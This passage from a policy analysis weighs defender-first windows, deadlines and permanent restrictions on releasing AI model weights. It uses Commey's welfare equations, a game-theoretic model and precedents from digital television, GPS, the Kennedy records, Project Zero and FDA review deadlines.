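#### Whether a deadline makes defenders faster

Commey treats the deployment rate as fixed, although supporters of deadlines mainly hope to change it. An older model of software flaws supports them. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long an official body should keep a flaw secret while the vendor writes a patch. They found that vendors typically release patches later than is best for society, and that the official body can get them to release sooner by shortening the secrecy period. A longer period did not always lead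 to a better patch.

Suppose a six-month deadline doubled the deployment rate from 2.5 to 5. The chance of a head start would then be about 80%, compared with 60% for a six-month window at the old rate and 72% for an endless one. But if the deadline didn't change the rate, cutting the window from one year to six months would lower the chance from 70% to 60%.

#### A more favorable estimate

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modeled the same kind of window in more detail and strongly favored it. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backward from the published repair.

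Giving both sides the same better AI model doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker has fewer steps. As the shared model advanced from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's losses hardly changed. When only the defender had Mythos Preview for a time, the frequency fell back to 0.27. The best length for this exclusive access was 24 weeks in the main case, which had two flaws, and 12 weeks with one flaw. Withholding the model from both sides was worse than this temporary exclusive access, because it gave the defender no advantage.

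How long the window should be is less certain than whether to have one. Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's skills by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts who read benchmark results, and they had no public data on the losses a delay causes. When they varied the skill estimates, a window remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases for each of the four model upgrades they studied.

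In their game, the attacker also stays one generation behind until the window closes, whatever other developers publish. If GLM-5.3 counts as an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview, its release after 143 days let attackers catch up 25 days before a 168-day window would have ended. Commey's equations allow for another developer's release ending the lag early, so they are more useful for judging a delay that foreign developers can cut short.

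### Which policy wins most often

The baseline uses a single guess for each of many uncertain inputs, so Commey also solved the equations for 2,048 combinations of input values, spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

Some form of publication was therefore best in about 82% of the combinations. This doesn't mean that publication has an 82% chance of being right, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. The shares also depend on the ranges the analyst picks. When Commey repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges, permanent control's share rose more than fourfold from the narrowest to the widest.

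| | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of casual misuse | 0.25 to 1.10 | 0.10 to 1.40 | 0 to 1.80 |
| Adversaries' search rate divided by defenders' | 0.60 to 2.20 | 0.30 to 3.00 | 0.15 to 4.00 |
| Irreversible loss from safeguarded release | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.90 |
| Permanent control is best in | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |

The wide ranges include more extreme cases, such as very severe misuse or an open release with no extra benefits, and some of these favor control. Someone who thinks those cases are realistic can use the same equations to defend a permanent restriction.

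The July version varied eleven inputs instead of thirteen, and control was best in 15.9% of combinations overall. Commey sorted these combinations into quarters. Control was best in 0.8% of the quarter with the least casual misuse and 38.4% of the quarter with the most. It was best in 25.7% of the quarter where adversaries were slowest relative to defenders and 11.4% of the quarter where they were fastest. The seriousness of casual misuse made a bigger difference than the speed of sophisticated adversaries, though public arguments about foreign models are mostly about speed.

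Control also did worse when Commey assumed larger one-time losses from control itself, for example if criminals break into the provider or a government captures it. Its share fell from 23.8% in the quarter with the smallest such losses to 9.9% in the quarter with the largest.

Safeguards did well even though users can remove them from open weights. At the baseline, they deter 62% of casual misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. A skilled attacker will remove them, but many petty criminals won't bother. If misuse is already very low, safeguards have little to prevent, and minimally restricted weights can be the better choice. Safeguarded release also did better when many independent defenders produced protection that one company couldn't. Its share rose from 27.8% in the quarter where this effect was weakest to 59.0% in the quarter where it was strongest.

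These results assume that everyone can use the weights on the day they appear. Commey also tested delays of up to nine months for each side to get them working. Release became less attractive when defenders took longer than adversaries, as they might with an AI model as large as Kimi K3.

### A deadline that the developer can reconsider

Commey models permanent control and a defender-first window as separate policies and assumes that the laboratory keeps to the one it announces. The dispute about indefinite vetoes is largely about whether a window can turn into permanent control. If companies use uncertainty to justify a lasting gap between open and closed models, as the AI Frontiers commentary claims, there is little reason to trust an announced release date. A company that sells hosted access also has a financial reason to postpone release.

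With the baseline figures, even a developer that cared only about social welfare would break its promise. When the 1.72 years are over, further waiting is worth about 0.18 a year, while the cost of delay is 0.10 a year. The developer had planned to stop waiting at that point because Commey discounts the value of waiting back to the start, which reduces it to 0.10 a year, but does not discount the cost of delay in the same way.

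If the developer repeated the calculation at the deadline, it would therefore extend the window by about 14 months, and then by about another year. Later extensions would get shorter but never fall below about nine and a half months, so the developer would never release the weights. This ignores Commey's two-year limit on any window.

By then most adversaries have a substitute and nearly all the selected defenders have protected themselves. The yearly balance of benefits and harms eventually becomes almost the same whether the weights are public or private. But publication still brings the irreversible loss of 0.38, and at a discount rate of 35%, postponing that loss for a year is worth about 0.13. Another year of delay loses only 0.10, so waiting always looks slightly better than publishing.

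An indefinite veto can therefore arise without bad faith, a rising standard or any remaining gap in the selected defenders' protection. It isn't necessarily a mistake either, since each extension improves welfare on these figures. The result reverses if the irreversible loss is below about 0.29 or if the cost of delay is above about 0.13 a year. Both thresholds fall well within Commey's reference ranges, 0.15 to 0.65 for the loss and 0.03 to 0.20 for the cost, and nobody has measured either quantity.

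A binding deadline would stop all extensions, including those where waiting is right. The equations don't show whether waiting is right more often than it is wrong, but they do show that a developer can't make its release date credible just by proving that the date was the best choice at the time it was set.

#### The limit on the window

Commey caps the window at two years, so the simulations can't show whether a three-year or ten-year delay would sometimes be better. The cap doesn't determine the baseline result, because welfare starts to fall after 1.72 years. But when the harm from casual misuse is set at 1.10 a year instead of 0.62, the best window is exactly two years at every adversary speed Commey plots, so a longer one might well have been better. The 1.72-year figure therefore shouldn't become a recommended length for real delays.

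#### Defenders who always finish

Commey's window ends on a date, but the deployment rate also suggests how long a readiness condition would last if the laboratory published as soon as defenders were protected. At a rate of 2.5, defenders would have an 8% chance of still being unprotected after one year. At a rate of 0.5, the chance is 61% after one year and 8% after five.

In both cases the wait eventually ends because the rate is constant. Critics of readiness conditions fear that the standard will rise or that defenses will stop improving, and a constant rate rules out both. The equations are therefore a poor test of the claim that society will never be ready, but they are better suited to showing that readiness can arrive too late to matter.

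Commey also treats the two searches as independent, so the model omits events that help adversaries and defenders at once, such as a foreign open release. When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, both sides could download it on the same day, though not everyone could use it equally well. Commey acknowledges this omission, and also that the equations don't let the two sides compete for scarce resources such as chips.

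### What nobody has measured

Commey describes all the baseline values as illustrative and lists six quantities that a real decision would need:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long it takes to turn access to an AI model into tested and installed protection.
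4. How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra protection broader access produces, and whether capability turns into attacks more cheaply than into protection.
6. How often hosted services block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months doesn't give the first of these, because a particular criminal group might steal a model sooner or need much longer to get a published one working. The faster-adversary case in the head-start table uses a similar number only to show what would follow if the two happened to match.

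The third quantity is probably the easiest to collect, because a laboratory already knows which defenders have early access and could ask them when they installed each repair. The fourth, casual misuse, is much harder to measure, yet it had the largest effect on whether permanent control came out best. Before a release, the people it would enable haven't attacked anyone with the AI model, and afterward investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

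## How deadlines and readiness tests have worked in other fields

Commey's equations can't show whether a deadline would make defenders work faster, and open-weight developers' delays have been too short to show it either. People in other fields have more experience with fixed dates, readiness tests and combinations of the two. The American precedents below are well documented but aren't a random sample, so they show how deadlines can hold or fail better than they show how often each happens.

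| Precedent | Deadline | Who could extend it | Grounds for an extension | Could anyone undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital television, 1997 law | End of 2006 | Each station | At least 15% of local households lacked digital reception | Largely, with a converter box |
| Digital television, 2006 law | February 17, 2009 | Congress | Any, but it had to pass a new law | Largely, with a converter box |
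| Accurate civilian GPS | 2006 | The president | Continued military need | Yes, the president could restore the restriction |
| Kennedy assassination records | October 26, 2017 | The president | Harm that outweighed the public interest | No |
| Google's disclosure of software flaws | 90 days | Google | A repair due within two weeks | No |
| Drug reviews | 6 to 12 months | The drug agency, which risked losing fees | None required | Partly, by withdrawing the drug |

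### A readiness test for television

In the 1990s Congress gave American television stations a second channel for digital broadcasts. A station could keep its old analog channel while viewers bought digital equipment, but then had to return it. Congress wanted the returned channels for wireless companies and for police and fire radios.

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 set a deadline of December 31, 2006 for ending analog television broadcasts, but a station could continue in analog if at least 15% of the households in its market had neither a digital television service nor a digital set or converter. This readiness test required about 85% of households to be able to receive digital television, and it had no final date.

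Viewers bought digital equipment more slowly than Congress had expected, and too few had it at the end of 2006. The rule gave them little reason to hurry, because analog broadcasts would continue until most of their neighbors had switched. A readiness condition for releasing model weights could stall in the same way. If water utilities know that a model will stay private until nine in ten of them have installed a repair, each can put off the work.

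The test also did nothing to help households that weren't ready. At a 2005 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the opening speaker complained that Congress had done nothing for the roughly 15% of households that relied entirely on an antenna. Some of these households could have lost their picture even in a market that passed the test. The hypothetical rule for water utilities has the same weakness because a developer can meet it while 200 of 2,000 utilities remain exposed.

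Congress replaced the readiness test for the switch to digital television with a fixed date of February 17, 2009, in a law signed in February 2006. The government offered $40 coupons toward converter boxes, but the program developed a waiting list, and about 13 million people held coupons that had expired. Internet News' *Congress Signs Off on DTV Delay* (2009) reported concern that 20 million mostly poor, elderly and rural households weren't ready. The House voted 264 to 158 for a delay, and President Obama signed the delay into law six days before the deadline.

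The *DTV Delay Act* (2009) moved the last day of analog broadcasting to June 12. A summary of the bill, *Digital TV Delay Act* (2009), called this a "one-time delay" to get coupons to households on the waiting list. Gomez, then acting head of NTIA, later told Congress that the coupon program had cleared the list. Full-power stations completed the switch on June 12.

The fixed date was delayed by less than four months, while the switch came almost two and a half years after the date in the 1997 law. Congress had to vote publicly to extend the fixed date, and the extra time had a specific purpose, whereas the readiness test allowed an extension without a vote or a plan.

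The switch to digital television shows how a readiness threshold can stall, but it is a poor guide to the harm from ending a delay too soon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* explains that a household that lost its analog signal could restore service with a converter box or a digital set. A hospital couldn't recover as easily from an attack aided by a released model. Television also had influential groups pressing for the switch, because wireless companies and emergency services wanted the old channels. Some people want withheld models released too, but the company that holds the weights may not.

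### Ending a restriction on GPS early

The American military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate through a feature called Selective Availability. It added errors of about 100 meters, which authorized users could remove. According to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, the military switched the feature on in March 1990, turned it off that September for the Gulf War, and restored it in July 1991. The military turned it off because American forces didn't have enough receivers that could remove the errors.

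By 1995, the accurate signal had good substitutes. A station at a known location can measure the error in its own GPS position and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a report by an expert committee of the National Research Council, found that such systems already provided accuracy of about one meter in most populated areas. Russia was also completing its own satellite system, which didn't degrade its civilian signal. The committee thought any enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station, which took less than an hour.

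The Defense Department disagreed. It expected enemies to use the ordinary GPS signal because that took less skill, and some officials argued that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations. People now disagree about withheld weights for similar reasons.

In advice published by the National Academies, the committee recommended turning the feature off immediately but keeping for three years the ability to restore it. President Clinton chose a slower course. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) stated an intention to end the degradation "within a decade" and to give the military time and resources to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue it, on the advice of the defense secretary and other officials.

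Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, at the first yearly review, almost six years early. According to memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that the feature had "minimal military utility" and that better civilian GPS would bring much larger economic and international benefits. The military could now block GPS in a particular region instead of degrading it for everyone. Clinton's advisers also hoped to discourage Europe from building a competing system, Galileo, but Europe built it anyway.

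This is evidence against the claim that whoever controls a restriction will always find a reason to keep it. The Defense Department recommended ending the feature after defending it five years earlier. But by then it had found a narrower form of protection, and the prospect of a foreign competitor gave the government a reason to act soon. A developer under pressure from foreign open models has a similar reason to act, but it cannot block published weights in one region.

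Clinton could also reverse his decision easily. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy, but the order to the Pentagon preserved the ability to degrade the signals again. The government did not decide until 2007 to buy satellites without that ability. *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, explains that this made the decision of 2000 permanent.

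A company can likewise tighten access to a hosted model after loosening it, but it can't do this with published weights. The GPS case therefore offers stronger support for regularly reviewing staged access than for setting a fixed publication date.

### The Kennedy records and the exception for harm

Congress passed the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* to end decades of secrecy about the assassination. The law set a presumption that agencies would disclose their records immediately, and it required full release within 25 years, by October 26, 2017. The president could hold a record back only by certifying that disclosure would cause an identifiable harm to military defense, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations, and that the harm outweighed the public interest.

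The law also required reviews before the final date. An independent board of five private citizens examined the records that agencies wanted to keep secret. To keep a record secret, an agency needed "clear and convincing evidence" of a harm listed in the law, although it could appeal to the president. The agencies and the National Archives then had to review postponed records periodically and publish reasons for any further delay.

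By the October 2017 deadline, the government had released about 272,000 records in full, nearly nine in ten, and still withheld about 34,000 in whole or in part. The Justice Department's *Temporary Certification Under the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act* (2017) reports that the Archives had begun reminding agencies of the date in 2014, but the agencies still asked for further postponement of about 31,000 of the remaining records.

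Two weeks before the deadline, the head of the Archives told the president that agencies might not have applied the legal standard correctly. Some agencies wanted to withhold information the government had already disclosed elsewhere. The Archives agreed that certain records might need protection, but said too little time was left to identify them.

On the day of the deadline, the Justice Department advised that the president could postpone the release of a whole group of records for up to six months without justifying the delay for each record. Its lawyers reasoned that earlier reviewers had examined the records individually and that many probably remained sensitive. They also warned that a law forcing the president to disclose sensitive material too soon might conflict with the Constitution. President Trump postponed the release, and further postponements followed.

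In practice, the agencies used the exception for harm to get more time for unfinished work. They had 25 years' notice, but nobody had sorted the dangerous records from the harmless ones. The independent board that might have ruled on their requests had closed in 1998, and in 2017 the Archives could object but couldn't overrule the agencies.

Anyone setting a deadline for releasing weights could apply this lesson by stating in the rule that an unfinished assessment is not evidence of harm, and by keeping the independent panel in place until the last decision. Officials might still use a power outside the rule, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

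Like model weights, the Kennedy records could not be made secret again once published. The law barred agencies from withholding records that were already public. The permanence of release makes the lawyers' caution easier to understand. If officials wanted more time to protect intelligence sources in decades-old files, they would probably want it even more for a model that might help someone design a virus.

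Delay is more harmful for a model, though, because historians can still use a record released six months late, while a model withheld for that long may be out of date.

### Ninety days to repair a software flaw

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, comes closest to automatic release. It gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the technical details. Google Project Zero (2019) said it adopted deadlines because fixes were taking a long time to reach users.

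In the first results, from February 2015, Google (2015) reported that software companies had repaired 85% of 154 fixed flaws within 90 days. The share was 95% among the 73 fixed flaws that Google had reported since October 2014. The 95% figure overstates how quickly companies made repairs, because it leaves out flaws that were still unrepaired. Even the oldest report in that group was less than five months old, so very slow repairs couldn't appear in it.

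Google then added an extension of up to 14 days. IT Pro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened* explained that the team would now publish an unrepaired flaw only if the company was going to miss the deadline by more than two weeks. Project Zero's data for February 2015 to July 2019 cover this policy:

| Result | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
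| Repaired during the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a repair | 60 | 3.1% |

Without the extension, the team would have published 298 flaws before users had a repair. Two more weeks were enough to repair 80% of them. A short extension can therefore prevent a lot of harm without making the deadline meaningless, if the repair is nearly finished.

The share of flaws repaired on time stayed high, at 97.7% according to Willis (2020), who worked on the team. Schoen (2022) found that companies had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws reported to them from 2019 to 2021, or 93.4%. The lower figure isn't evidence of a decline, because it counts late repairs as fixes and its total includes 14 flaws that companies chose not to fix and three whose deadlines hadn't arrived.

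None of these figures show how quickly the same companies would have acted without a deadline. Project Zero had no comparison group, so the results have to be compared with its account of slow repairs in earlier years. The results fit the model by Arora and colleagues, in which software companies release patches sooner if the secrecy period is shorter.

Project Zero has since changed the incentives in ways that would suit a defender-first window. NetSec.news' *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a policy that gives a company another 30 days of secrecy, so that users can install the fix, only if the company finishes it within 90 days. The deadline drops to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The illustrative clause for weights similarly cuts the delay short when another developer publishes an equivalent model.

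In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it names the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. According to Willis (2025), it also publishes the report date and the date the 90-day deadline ends. Anyone can then see that a deadline is in effect without learning what the flaw is.

Project Zero keeps to its deadline partly because it doesn't have to fix the bugs it publishes. A software company may want more time, but Project Zero gains little by granting it. The team also applies the deadline to Google's own products, which accounted for 60 of the 376 reports in Schoen's data. An AI developer that sets its own release date, by contrast, has a financial reason to delay if it earns money while the weights stay private.

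Publishing a flaw is as irreversible as publishing weights, and Project Zero published 60 unfixed flaws. But each disclosure exposed only one flaw, which the software company could still fix the following week. A model that finds and exploits flaws could threaten thousands of products at once.

The repair rates may not carry over either. Microsoft, Apple and Google received 64% of the reports from 2019 to 2021, and all three have far more engineers than a small water utility. They also had fewer flaws to repair. Project Zero's 1,927 cases came over more than four years, while the organizations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in less than five months. A company that can repair one flaw in 90 days may need much longer to repair a hundred.

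### What hurried drug reviews cost

Deadlines can also lead people to make worse decisions, and some of the best evidence of this comes from drug regulation. Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. A law passed that year let the agency collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on nine in ten applications by a deadline of six months for priority drugs and twelve months (later ten) for most others.

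The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The additional reviewers probably account for some of that improvement. No law forced the FDA to meet the deadline for any particular drug, but missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. By that definition, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others.

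The FDA found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, the rate was 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others.

Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change them noticeably. A rough statistical calculation puts the underlying gap between 2 and 18 percentage points. The corrected data still show a gap in the same direction as the original data, but they are a weak basis for estimating exactly how much risk a deadline adds.

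A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), examines when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. This sixth-month peak didn't exist before the deadlines.

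They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. These figures are adjusted for the disease the drug treats, how many earlier drugs treated it, whether the drug had priority and how much experience the company had.

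Nobody assigned drugs to the deadline group at random, so the difference may come from the drugs themselves. Reviewers may take longer over drugs whose evidence is hard to judge, and those drugs might have caused more problems even without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers rushed the final steps, such as writing the label and consulting outside experts. FDA staff had complained about this in a 2003 survey, and drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an expert committee. But the researchers didn't directly test whether rushing caused the problems, and they acknowledge that deadlines may still have done more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner.

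A panel that has to decide by day 180 whether to release a model could face the same pressure. The harm from a bad approval would be harder to limit, because weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. The FDA can't undo the injuries a drug has caused, but it can add a warning or withdraw the drug. Approvals in the final days before a deadline therefore deserve a second check, perhaps by evaluators who didn't take part in the first review.

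The drug deadlines also required a decision, and the FDA could meet them by refusing approval. A panel reviewing the release of model weights could likewise meet its deadline by refusing, so the quality of its reasons would matter as much as whether it decided on time.

### Which features made deadlines hold

The most important difference between these rules was how easily someone could extend the deadline. Project Zero gave software companies more time only if they had nearly finished a fix, and Congress needed a majority in both chambers to move the television date. Both deadlines mostly held. Under the 1997 law, however, a station could get an extension just because its viewers were slow to switch to digital television, and in 2017 the president could postpone the release of thousands of Kennedy records with a single certification.

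Who judged requests for delay also mattered. The board that reviewed the Kennedy records and the team at Project Zero had little to gain from delay. The agencies that asked to withhold records in 2017 were protecting their own secrets. The GPS decision shows that an interested party can recommend ending a restriction, but the Defense Department had a replacement ready and no sales to lose.

Deadlines worked better when someone paid for the preparation. Coupons helped households buy converter boxes, and company fees paid for more drug reviewers. The 2009 delay was needed partly because the coupons ran short. A 180-day deadline for utilities to install repairs could also slip if the rule gave them no money or engineers.

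Nobody in these cases had to make an irreversible release that they believed could kill thousands of people. Project Zero kept to its deadlines when the release was irreversible but the danger was limited. Officials who feared serious harm from the Kennedy records used the exception. If a law required a developer to publish a model by a set date, and the model might start a pandemic, officials would probably find a way to stop the release.

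Project Zero is therefore the best precedent for models whose main danger is their ability to find software flaws. It supports a short delay with a public end date and one brief extension for repairs that are nearly finished, though 90 days may be too short to repair as many flaws as a strong model finds. For biological dangers, a yearly decision like the one on GPS is a better starting point. An independent board could examine each model separately and require strong evidence for withholding it, as the Kennedy board did for each record.
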